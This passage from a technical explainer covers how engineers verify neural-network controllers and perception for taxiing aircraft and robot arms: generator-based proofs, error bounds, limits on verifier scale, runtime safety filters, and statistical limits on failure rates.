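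The generator's output has the same format as the controller's input, so the researchers could join the two into one network that turns four numbers into two estimates. The verifier never needs a set of images, only ranges for the four inputs. The rest of the analysis resembles the closed-loop methods for ordinary controllers:

1. Divide the possible states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm by half a degree.
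2. For each cell, bound the steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the latent variables, using zonotopes and input splitting.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could enter next.
4. Work backwards from the cells outside the runway to find all cells from which the aircraft might leave it, and forwards from the starting cells to find where it can end up.

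The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any sideways position within its edges if the heading error is reasonably small. In the undecided cells, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, where it probably has too little room to turn back. When the aircraft starts within the runway's edges with a heading error under 10 degrees, the enclosure shrinks for 16 seconds and then stops changing, leaving a small region around the centreline that the modelled aircraft never leaves. These results hold however the generated view changes, because the bounds in step 2 cover all latent values at every time step.

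The joined network is no longer hard to verify. In 2026, nine tools solved all 60 VNN-COMP problems that use it. In each problem, the tool must check whether the network's output stays close to that of a simpler model.

### Does the generator produce the right images?

The proof covers only images that the generator can make. If real runways look different, the aircraft may behave differently. To measure this difference, Katz and colleagues took each recorded image and used a verifier to find the closest image the generator could make.

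They did this for two versions of the generator. Both were smaller networks based on a larger one, because verifiers at the time mostly required plain ReLU layers. They chose the version trained to copy the larger generator's images, and it closely matched most of the recorded images. Its largest error was a slightly wrong angle for the runway's edge line. They trained the other version directly against the discriminator, and it seemed to produce only views between the centreline dashes. A verifier could have returned a valid proof for that version too, but the proof would have applied only to a runway without dashes.

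Measuring these distances can expose a bad generator, but it cannot show that a good one covers every image the camera might record. The closest generated image is rarely identical to the recorded one, and the proof does not cover the difference. Allowing small pixel changes around every generated image would cover some of it, but Katz and colleagues leave this for future work. They also measured the distances on the training images, which all came from one simulator and one 200-metre stretch of runway. They list other weather and other times of day as further work.

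Image size also limits what can be proved. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the original camera images had 200 by 360 colour pixels, or 216,000 values, before they were reduced to 128 values. The controller takes the reduced image as its input, so the reduction doesn't invalidate the proof. But a controller that used the full image would need a generator that could produce images of that size, and both networks would be much harder to verify.

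A generator can also make a counterexample ambiguous. In another VNN-COMP benchmark, one network generates an image for a given distance, and a second estimates the distance from that image. The verifier has to prove that the two distances roughly agree. α,β-CROWN proved this in 8 of 21 problems and refuted it in 12. Each refutation shows that the two distances can differ by too much, but the cause may be that the generator drew the scene at the wrong distance.

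### Perception as a table of errors

Engineers can also leave images out of the proof and describe only the perception network's mistakes. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Pasareanu and colleagues do this for TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway. They divide the aircraft's sideways position into five bands and count how often the network reports each band for each true one. These counts form a table called a confusion matrix.

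On 11,108 test images, TaxiNet reported the correct band 62% of the time. It was least accurate when the aircraft was in the outermost band on one side, where mistakes matter most. It reported the correct band in 25% of those images and the middle band in 38%. A runtime check that rejected about 18% of all images raised accuracy in that band only from 25% to 30%.

The analysis then replaces the camera and the network with a random draw from the table. At each step, the reported band is drawn using the frequencies measured for the modelled aircraft's true band, and the aircraft steers according to the reported band. A program can compute the exact probability that the modelled aircraft leaves the taxiway without having to verify a neural network.

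The model's main weakness is that it draws the network's output independently at every step. If an aircraft stayed in that outermost band for five steps, the model would give a probability of $0.38^5$, or 0.8%, that the network reports the middle band every time. But if a shadow on the taxiway causes the mistake, the shadow will probably still be there one step later, and the true probability could be much closer to 38%.

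*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses one such lasting cause, lighting. It splits the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and builds a separate table for each group. Using one pooled table amounts to assuming that the lighting changes at random from step to step. Separate tables remove that assumption for lighting, but not for skid marks, wet tarmac or anything else that isn't labelled in the data.

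### Worst-case errors

A proof that assumes only a limit on the size of the camera's error does not need to model how successive errors are related. Suppose the stopping robot starts 2 m from the obstacle at 1 m/s. With perfect vision, it stops 0.93 m short. If the camera always overestimates the distance by 0.5 m, the robot starts braking half a metre closer to the obstacle and stops 0.43 m short. If the overestimate varies between 0 and 0.5 m, the robot starts braking no later than this. In the model, the robot therefore never hits the obstacle as long as the overestimate stays below 0.93 m, whatever the images look like.

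Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, apply this idea to more complicated systems. They assume that the estimated state equals the true state plus an error within fixed limits, and they let an imagined opponent choose the error at every moment. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability then computes

$$V(x) = \min_{e(\cdot)} \; \min_{t} \; \ell(x(t)),$$

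where $\ell$ is the margin to failure, $x(t)$ is the trajectory that starts at $x$, and $e(\cdot)$ is the error over time. For the taxiing aircraft, $\ell$ can be the distance to the edge of the runway. If $V(x)$ is positive, no permitted sequence of errors leads to failure from $x$. The solver works backwards in time on a grid of states, so strictly speaking its answer is a numerical approximation, whereas reachability tools compute enclosures.

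Lin and colleagues analysed a taxiing controller with practically the same steering rule as the one above. They based their limits on perception error on the errors a network had made on simulated runway images. When the limits included 99.68% of those errors, an aircraft starting on the centreline stayed on the runway for 20 seconds, even under the worst errors within the limits. The same controller failed when the limits were widened to include 99.7%, although other settings of its two steering gains remained safe.

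About one image in 310 therefore produced an error outside the proven limits. If the camera took one picture a second and the errors were independent, about 6% of 20-second runs would contain at least one such error. The proof does not apply to those runs, although a single large error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway. A smeared lens or a failing sensor could also produce errors unlike any in the test set.

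In their other example, a neural network controls a lunar rover driving in the dark. The error in the rover's position estimate grows by up to 0.1 m per second in each direction until it switches on its headlights. α,β-CROWN took about half an hour to bound the network's commands on a grid of 100 million combinations of state and time. The researchers used these bounds to compute how long the rover could drive from each state before it needed light.

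They also simulated the conventional controller that the network had learned to imitate. Ten thousand runs from each state, with errors drawn at random, missed many unsafe states that the worst-case analysis found. In a simpler test with one obstacle and a neural controller, the region that the set-based tool NNV marked as potentially unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large. NNV put a new box around the reachable states at every step, which causes the growth familiar from closed-loop verification.

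### From camera image to arm movement

Many newer robots use a single network that takes the camera image and outputs the motion, so they have no separate position estimate to which an error limit could apply. In *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a simulated arm of this kind that puts a bowl into a drawer and closes it. They ask how much the arm's commands change if its camera has shifted by up to 1 mm and turned by up to 1 degree about each axis. The shift limit is 100 times as large as the one in MetaRoom, and the turn limit is 4,000 times as large.

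No enclosure of the full network's possible outputs is tight enough to be useful, so the method splits the network in two. A large image network, whose weights stay fixed, reduces the picture to 32 numbers, and a small network turns those numbers into the next ten movements. During training, the program propagates a zonotope, a geometric shape that encloses a set of possible inputs, through the small network only and penalises that network when the resulting set of outputs is wide.

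The final guarantee is statistical. The researchers placed the camera at a random pose for each of 200 runs, recorded each run's largest change in any command, and took the second-largest of the 200 values. In a new run under the same conditions, the largest change stays below this value with probability at least 99%. Across three training runs, the median of this value was 0.111 in the arm's command units, compared with 0.191 after ordinary training.

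They do not offer the zonotope itself as a guarantee because it was typically about 16 times as wide as the largest change found by a deliberate attack, and because no proof connects the camera's movement to the 32 numbers. In a broader test, the policy trained this way reached 85% success both with and without camera shifts on only three of ten tasks. A bound on the change in commands also doesn't show whether the arm hits anything.

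Of these recent results, the taxiing proof by Lin and colleagues establishes the most about a whole control loop, because it covers 20 seconds of the aircraft's motion under the worst permitted errors. The proof can cover this much because it leaves out the camera images.

### Scenes and arrays of numbers

A proof about pixel changes concerns only arrays of numbers, so the mathematics is the same whether the box of allowed pixel values surrounds a picture of a pallet or a picture of static. MetaRoom's proofs do cover a physical change, because each box contains every view within the tested range of camera movement, but that range is too small to matter to a robot.

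A proof that uses an image generator is also about pixel arrays. It is evidence about real runways only to the extent that the generator can reproduce what the camera will see, and somebody has to measure that on recorded images. Error tables and error limits describe scenes, since they compare an estimate with the aircraft's true position. But their numbers come from a test set, so the conclusion depends on how closely those images match the place where the robot will work. Among these methods, only the geometric one derives the pixels from the scene itself, and it works for road signs and painted runways.

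## How large a network can be verified?

How hard a network is to verify depends on what it computes, how large a region the specification covers and how the developers trained it, so no single number of neurons or weights marks the limit. Verifiers have proved or disproved properties of image classifiers with millions of weights, but in the worst case they can fail on a network with a few hundred neurons.

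### A logical formula written as a network

The Reluplex paper showed in 2017 that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Finding a counterexample is in NP because running the network once shows whether a proposed input breaks the specification. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be translated into this one, so a method that always verified networks quickly could solve all of them quickly. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

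One such translation starts from a logical formula and asks whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. Suppose the formula is a list of clauses that must all hold, and one of them is "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". Write true as 1 and false as 0, make each variable an input between 0 and 1, and give this clause the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$. The neuron returns 1 if $a$ and $b$ are false and $c$ is true, which is the only combination that breaks the clause. For the other seven combinations it returns 0. With one neuron $h_j$ for each clause, the output

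$$y_1 = 1 - \sum_j h_j$$

equals 1 exactly when the whole formula is true.

However, setting every input to 0.5 also gives $y_1 = 1$ for any list of three-variable clauses, since $0.5 - 0.5 - 0.5$ is negative. A second output excludes such inputs:

$$y_2 = \sum_i \bigl(x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)\bigr).$$

Each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so $y_2$ is zero only if every input is 0 or 1. The specification is that no set of inputs gives both $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$. A counterexample gives values for the variables that make the formula true, and a proof shows that no such values exist.

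Ladner and colleagues describe a VNN-COMP benchmark of 100 networks built on this principle, with up to 100 variables and five clauses per variable. A network of the maximum size needs only 700 neurons in one hidden layer, but its 100 variables can take $2^{100}$ combinations of values.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks of a given size, and trained networks are usually much easier to verify. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, and the best tools prove or disprove every standard property within two minutes.

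### What makes a proof expensive

The number of ReLUs whose sign is undecided matters more than the total number. Another VNN-COMP benchmark, Relusplitter, demonstrates this by making verification problems harder without changing what the network computes. It turns stable neurons into unstable ones. Suppose a neuron's input $z$ always lies between 1 and 3, so that the neuron simply returns $z$. Two neurons can do the same job:

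$$z = 2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - z).$$

Both neurons in the pair have an undecided sign. Straight-line bounds were exact for the original neuron, but the pair's upper bound is at least 0.5 too high somewhere in the range until the verifier splits the problem.

A larger input region also leaves the signs of more neurons' sums undecided. The sum in the braking controller's neuron is always positive for distances up to 1 m and speeds from 0.5 to 1 m/s, but its sign depends on the state if the specification extends to 3 m. Splitting the input region can compensate for this only if there are few inputs.

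Transformers, the type of network behind language models and most large robot policies, contain operations that splitting never makes linear. An attention layer computes scores for how relevant each part of the input is to every other part by multiplying numbers that both depend on the input. It then converts the scores to weights, using exponentials and a division, and multiplies the weights by other numbers that depend on the input. If two numbers each lie between −1 and 1, any linear lower bound on their product is at least 1 too low when both are 0. Halving both ranges gives four cases, each with an error of at least 0.25 at its midpoint. Further splitting shrinks the error but never removes it, whereas a single split makes a ReLU exactly linear in each case.

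GPU memory can limit the size of a verifiable network before computing time does. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard bound-propagation programs keep all the weights and linear-bound coefficients on one GPU. Between two consecutive layers of 50,000 neurons each, a full matrix of coefficients has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 10 GB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split these matrices among several GPUs, using techniques developed for training large models.

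### Benchmark sizes in 2026

The networks in VNN-COMP cover a wide range of sizes.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft advisories | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| Image generator with distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
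| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 |

The VGG-16 classifier is by far the largest network, with 138 million parameters, but its 18 problems start with changes to a single pixel. When only one input can change, most neurons' values barely change and keep their sign, so most of the parameters only multiply nearly fixed numbers. The problems in which all 150,528 input values can change are much harder, although the network is the same.

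The parameter counts of the lattice networks are misleading for another reason. Many of the weights are zero because the designer stacked many separate computations into one fully connected network so that more tools could read it. The network also has only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input region into small squares.

The vision transformers are small because attention is hard to bound. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, gave them only two or three layers. It also replaced layer normalization, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalization, which is a fixed linear step after training. The two networks classify only about 60% of the test images correctly. The team kept the benchmark difficult by removing problems that a basic method could prove and those for which an attack found a counterexample.

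Ladner and colleagues' overview also lists up to 37 million parameters for the YOLO object detector, but that row looks like a copying error. The row lists at most 308 inputs, the same as for a benchmark on database software, whereas each of the detector's images has 8,112 colour values.

Networks in closed-loop benchmarks are much smaller. According to Sasaki and colleagues, none of the controllers in the 2026 ARCH competition has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. One reason is that overestimates carry forward from one control step to the next.

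### Training a network to be easier to verify

Two networks of the same size can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The ARCH competition includes two controllers for a robot that has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in six seconds. Both have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the network learns by trial and error from individual states. For the other, the trainers represented each uncertain state as a set and updated the weights using the whole set, which favours networks that don't amplify small differences.

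| Tool | Ordinary training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Proved, 135 s | Proved, 22 s |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | Proved, 8 s |

CORA's developers have worked on this kind of training, but the other tools benefited too. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting region into 640 pieces for the first controller and only 25 for the second.

Training of this kind doesn't make every proof quick. For another VNN-COMP benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be provably robust, meaning that no small change to the pixels alters their answer. α,β-CROWN then checked each network on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, and these alone took about 35 days of computing.

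The results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, show the advantages and disadvantages of a wider network. Colour values range from 0 to 255, and the table gives the largest change allowed in any value.

| Network | Allowed change | Correct on original images | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
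| Standard width | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wider | 8 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

With a change of 2, the wider network is more accurate but has fewer proofs, though it may still be more robust. If every query that timed out had ended in a proof, the wider network would have reached 74.6% and the other 72.6%. A developer who picks the network with more proofs may therefore be picking the one that is easier to verify.

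The verifier rarely times out on the networks trained for the larger change, but these networks are much less accurate. They mislabel more than 40% of ordinary images, so a robot that relied on one for its camera would not be useful, even though the network can be verified quickly.

### Robot policies with billions of parameters

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. OpenVLA, one such model listed in *LEAP* (2026), has about 7 billion parameters. That is 50 times as many as VGG-16 and roughly 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers in VNN-COMP, which are a closer comparison because OpenVLA also uses attention. The competition allows 100 seconds per problem on those transformers. If verification time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, a problem that took the full 100 seconds would take almost four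 months on OpenVLA, and the result would cover small changes to one image.

Even an instant verifier would need a specification, and nobody knows how to write a useful one for the whole model. The set of images is as hard to define as it was for smaller camera networks. The set of instructions is also hard to define, because a vocabulary of 30,000 word pieces allows more than $10^{89}$ sequences of 20 pieces, and no formula separates the sensible ones from the rest. Verifiers can instead enclose small changes to the numbers that represent a sentence, as *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) does with zonotopes. But most points in such a set don't correspond to actual words, just as most patterns of faint noise don't correspond to a view of a room.

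The required output is just as hard to state. For example, whether the gripper should move 2 cm to the left depends on where the bowl is, and the verifier would have to know that independently of the network. *LEAP* notes that the only way to test such a model's action is to run it on the robot, so an invalid action is discovered only after it fails. Developers therefore rely on trials and statistics.

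Many of these models also run a network several times for each command. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes some that produce an action piece by piece and others that use diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it in repeated passes. A proof about one command would have to cover every pass, and a proof about a task would also need equations for the objects the robot touches.

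Research on language models shows how large a network current methods can handle. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a zonotope method to GPT-2, a text model from 2019 with 124 million parameters and 12 attention layers. The method checks whether the model predicts the same next word after a small change to the numbers that represent its input. At one size of change, it certified 20 of 50 samples.

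The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment, so these certificates are not proofs. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, the researchers found no wrong certificates in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. A sound verifier would need an error bound that holds for every input in the region.

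The NeuralSAT team is working on the same problem. Duong, Le and Nguyen's *ZonoGPT* (2026), which Ladner and colleagues list among the publications behind NeuralSAT, aims to provide an abstract domain for large GPT models. An abstract domain is a family of sets, such as boxes or zonotopes, with rules for passing them through a network. A domain suited to attention would also help with robot policies, which contain attention layers too, but it would not supply the missing specification.

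### Proving a network in pieces

If a network is too large to analyse at once, a verifier can cut it into consecutive pieces and use assume-guarantee reasoning, an old technique for large programs. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives the basic rule. If one component satisfies the property whenever an assumption $A$ holds, and another component guarantees $A$, then the two together satisfy the property.

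In a network, $A$ can be a box that contains every possible output of the first piece. It is difficult to find a box small enough for the second proof to succeed but large enough to provably contain all of those outputs. CoVeNN, the method in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, searches for one from both sides. In a small example from the paper, the first piece has two outputs.

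1. A quick calculation encloses the outputs between −5 and 5 and between −10 and 10. The second proof fails for this box.
2. The program searches for extreme outputs and finds values only between −2 and 2 and between −4 and 4. This smaller box is probably not a valid guarantee.
3. The program guesses a box in between, from −3 to 3 and from −5 to 5, and asks a verifier to prove it. The proof fails, but the verifier's bounds show that −4 to 4 and −7 to 7 is valid.
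4. With this box as the assumption, the second proof succeeds.

The researchers tested CoVeNN on 140 robustness properties of seven image networks, with a 24 GB GPU and a limit of one hour per property. NeuralSAT alone proved only 14 and α,β-CROWN alone proved only 11, mostly because they ran out of memory on the larger networks. CoVeNN proved 95 with NeuralSAT as its underlying verifier, and 45 when it skipped the refinement in steps 2 and 3. The deepest network had 110 layers and 706,000 parameters. CoVeNN cut it into three pieces and proved 13 of its 20 properties.

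CoVeNN never reports a counterexample, so a failed proof leaves the property open. Of the 45 properties it failed to prove with NeuralSAT, three are known to hold, and no verifier in the study settled the other 42. The deepest network in these tests has about one ten-thousandth of OpenVLA's parameters. More cuts would save more memory, but each cut replaces the exact links between neurons with a box, which is a separate range for each neuron. This introduces an overestimate that passes through all the later layers.

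Engineers can use the same reasoning to separate the network from the rest of the robot. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) uses a language called Vehicle, in which an engineer specifies what the network must guarantee. Vehicle translates this specification into a query for the verifier Marabou, an assumption for a theorem prover used to verify the whole system, and a training objective for the network. Much as with a control envelope, Marabou then doesn't have to analyze the plant, but the network must still be small enough for Marabou to verify.

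### A small component with the last word

Another approach is to leave the large policy unverified and check each command before the robot carries it out. Suppose a vision-language-action model drives the stopping robot, which has a top speed of 1 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s², and receives a command every 0.1 s. A filter passes each command on unless the obstacle is within 0.225 m, in which case the filter applies full braking. The robot travels at most 0.1 m between commands and needs at most 0.125 m to stop, so it can still stop in time after any command the filter passes. By induction, the robot never hits a stationary obstacle, provided it starts more than 0.225 m away.

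This proof doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds whether the network has one neuron or 7 billion parameters. It does depend on the distance measurement and the brakes, and it needs a fallback that is always safe. Stopping in place is a safe fallback for a cart, but not for a drone in flight or a robot in mid-stride.

For robot arms, researchers use filters based on barrier functions. *VLSA* (2025) surrounds the gripper and the obstacles with ellipsoids and defines a function $h$ that is at least zero while the arm is in a safe position. The filter looks for the command closest to the policy's that keeps $h$ from becoming negative. Suppose the gripper is 5 cm from the forbidden zone, and the filter lets each step cover at most half the remaining distance. If the policy commands a 4 cm movement towards the zone, the filter shortens it to 2.5 cm. The next step can cover at most 1.25 cm,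 so the gripper never enters the zone.

This guarantee depends on accurate ellipsoids, and *VLSA* constructs $h$ from the camera image and the instruction. If the vision software overlooks a glass, the filter has no ellipsoid for it, and the arm can knock it over despite the proof. Perception must therefore still be trusted, even though the large policy need not be.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes FEARL, a design in which the safety component is a small network with its own sensors. A large model processes the image and the instruction and passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to the small network. The small network also receives sensor readings, such as laser distances, and chooses the action. It has two layers of 32 neurons each. In the version that uses SmolVLA, an off-the-shelf vision-language-action model, the small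 network has 27 inputs and only about 2,000 weights and biases.

Under the specification, the small network must never choose certain actions for certain sensor readings, such as driving forward when something is close ahead. This must hold for every value the large model could send. Even if the large model's output is completely wrong, it cannot make the small network break the rule within the region where the rule has been proved.

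The analysis divides the small network's inputs into a certified region and the rest. In the certified region, the robot carries out the network's chosen action directly. Elsewhere, a runtime check called a shield replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. Corsi and colleagues report no safety violations in any of their simulated environments with the shield active. They also moved one policy to a physical robot without retraining it.

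Their guarantee is weaker than "certified" suggests, because the tool they use relies partly on sampling. It guarantees only that, with high probability, at most a small fraction $\rho$ of the certified region is unsafe. The robot can spend a larger fraction of its time in that unsafe part. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.1%, the certified region covers 90% of the possible inputs, and the robot visits some inputs 50 times as often as it would if it spread its time evenly. The bound then allows violations in up to 4.5% of steps. In principle, a sound verifier could recheck the certified boxes, since the network is so small.

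The small network also has no protection against anything its sensors miss. For indoor navigation, it receives 11 laser distance readings across the 180 degrees in front of the robot. If the beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are about 0.6 m apart at a distance of 2 m, so a chair leg can stand between them. The rule also doesn't cover whether the robot goes to the right place, carries the right object or follows an instruction it should have refused, all of which is left to the large model.

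A filter can also make the policy worse at its task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) notes that each correction can move the robot into situations absent from its training demonstrations. The filter may keep the arm away from the glass, and the policy may then fail to find a way around it. The paper's remedy is to collect more varied demonstrations, so that the policy has examples to follow after the filter intervenes. Corsi and colleagues instead try to enlarge the certified region during development, because the shield can change the robot's behaviour only outside that region.

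## What do testing and statistics show where proof is out of reach?

A robot policy with billions of parameters is too large for today's verifiers, but engineers can still run it, on the robot or in a simulator. They can search for a run that goes wrong, or they can sample runs at random and use the results to estimate how often the robot will fail.

### Searching for a failure

A search works best with a measure of how close each run came to failing. For the stopping robot, this can be the distance left to the obstacle when it stops. Suppose the robot always starts 2 m from the obstacle at 1 m/s, and the search varies how slippery the floor is. On a dry floor, the robot stops 0.93 m short. If the floor limits braking to 0.5 m/s², it stops 0.84 m short, and at 0.3 m/s² only 0.25 m short. All three runs succeed, but the margin shrinks as the floor gets more slippery, so the search can try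 even slipperier floors. At 0.25 m/s², the robot hits the obstacle.

A gradient attack computes that direction instead of finding it by trial. Verifiers already use these attacks to search for counterexamples when they check a network on its own. For a closed loop, the attack must also differentiate through every step of the simulator. This often fails when the robot touches things, because a tiny shift can determine whether a gripper catches a cup or misses it.

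An optimiser without gradients can run a batch of scenarios, keep those with the smallest margins and generate new ones close to them. When only a few runs are practical, it can instead fit a simple statistical model to the results so far and use that to pick the next scenario. Searching over a single number describing the floor is easy, but a scenario on a busy pavement may involve the positions and speeds of a dozen people, and the optimiser can get stuck on a near miss and fail to find a crash elsewhere.

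Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision avoidance, chooses the disturbances step by step. A second program uses reinforcement learning to control the environment. Its reward rises when the robot fails and falls when the disturbances are unlikely, which steers it towards the most likely way to fail. For the robot on the track, with $x' = 0.5x + \epsilon$, suppose the gusts $\epsilon$ follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The robot starts at its target and fails if it ends up 0.4 m away. A calm step followed by a gust of 0.4 m would make it fail, but a gust of 0.16 m followed by one of 0.32 m would too, and is about five times as likely.

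A failure found by any of these methods is conclusive for the simulated robot, because anyone can replay the run and see the robot violate the specification. Whether the physical robot fails in the same way depends on how well the simulator matches it. A search that finds nothing proves very little, because it may have started in the wrong place or stopped too early. It also doesn't give a failure rate, because it doesn't test conditions in proportion to how often they occur in use. Measures of how much of the network the tests exercised, such as neuron coverage, don't give a failure rate either.

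### What a clean record shows

Random trials do support a failure rate. If the robot fails with probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

At 95% confidence, the failure rate could be as high as 26% after ten runs without a failure, and 3% after 100. A single failure in 100 runs raises the limit to about 4.7%. Kresse and colleagues ran a simulated car 1,000 times without a failure, but it could still fail in up to 0.3% of runs, which is consistent with the possible collision that their set-based analysis found. The 95% means that this procedure will give a limit below the true rate in at most one case in 20.

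Doubling the number of test runs only halves the upper limit they can place on the failure rate, so very low failure rates are impossible to demonstrate in practice. To show that a robot fails at most once in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure. That would take one robot about 342,000 years, or a fleet of 10,000 robots about 34 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument at NASA about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would take 1.14 million years to see one failure when testing one unit, and 114 years when testing 10,000.

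They also examined a common shortcut, in which developers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs. The last would cause a failure so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. The shortcut is even less convincing for a neural network, because retraining the network to fix one failure may introduce others.

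*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that one part of IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing, while another notes how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

Simulation can reduce the time needed for testing. A thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would get through ten billion hours in about 14 months, but the resulting failure rate would apply only to the simulated robot in simulated conditions.

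### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling is the main reply to Butler and Finelli's argument. It draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of a scenario $x$ in normal use, and $q(x)$ its density in the tests. The estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

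where $F$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

Suppose engineers believe the best braking a floor allows is equally likely to be anything between 0.2 and 4 m/s². The stopping robot crashes below about 0.26 m/s², so about 1.6% of ordinary random runs end in a crash. A batch of 100 runs would contain no crash about one time in five. If the engineers test only floors between 0.2 and 0.4 m/s², about 30% of the runs crash. These floors make up 5.3% of the assumed range, so the overall crash rate is 30% of 5.3%, which is again about 1.6%. Ordinary sampling would need more than 25 times as many runs to estimate the rate this precisely.

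The tests must still cover every condition in which the robot can fail. If the robot also tipped over on floors with excellent grip, tests only on slippery floors would not reveal this failure.

The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of floors. If the floors in the real warehouse range only from 0.2 to 1 m/s², the same simulated crashes imply a failure rate of 7.4%, and running more simulations cannot show which assumption is right. To estimate the rate of very rare failures, engineers have to know how common the most extreme conditions are, and they usually have the least data about those. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, mention earlier work that used importance sampling to assess a self-driving policy, but caution that the real distribution of environments is hard to model, which can bias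 the resulting guarantee.

### Limits that hold for the next run

When engineers need a limit on a quantity, such as the error in a predicted position, they can use conformal prediction to derive one from recorded errors. Suppose there are 200 recorded runs, and the next run comes independently from the same distribution. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among the 201 errors. It exceeds the second-largest recorded error only if it ranks first or second, which has a probability of 2/201, just under 1%. The second-largest recorded error is therefore a 99% limit for the next run. Huang and colleagues derived their limit on the robot arm's commands this way.

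The method needs no knowledge of the network or the shape of the distribution. But with $n$ recorded runs, it can't guarantee a chance of exceeding the limit below $1/(n+1)$, so a one-in-a-billion guarantee would again need about a billion runs. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) add in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* that such a limit doesn't describe the tail of the distribution. In the remaining 1% of runs, the error could be slightly above the limit or catastrophic.

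The scenario approach applies when engineers use the sampled conditions to choose a design. They might draw 100 random floors and set the robot's speed limit to the highest value at which it stops in time on all of them. The theorem then bounds the probability $\varepsilon$ that the chosen design fails in a new scenario. For $N$ scenarios, $d$ adjustable settings and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ solves

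$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} = 0.05.$$

With one setting, this is the formula for a clean record, so the speed limit fails on at most 3% of new floors. With ten settings, the bound rises to about 15%, because a design with more settings can fit the sampled floors too closely. The standard theorem also requires a convex problem, in which any blend of two acceptable designs is acceptable. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the theorem is better suited to choosing a few settings around a fixed network.

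### When use differs from the trials

Both methods, like the limit for a clean record, assume that the trials and later use share a distribution. Vincent and colleagues note that a tester can easily break this assumption, for instance by running trials while the light fades at sunset. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that trials can be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator. For example, a hundred runs with one cup are weak evidence about performance with other cups.

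A robot also influences the data it receives, so the 600 commands in a one-minute run are not 600 independent trials. Relying on a statistical limit can make that limit invalid. Suppose engineers record how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths while the robot keeps 2 m away, and obtain a 99% limit of 0.5 m. If the engineers then let the robot pass at 0.6 m, people will step aside or stop, and the recorded deviations will no longer describe how people move.

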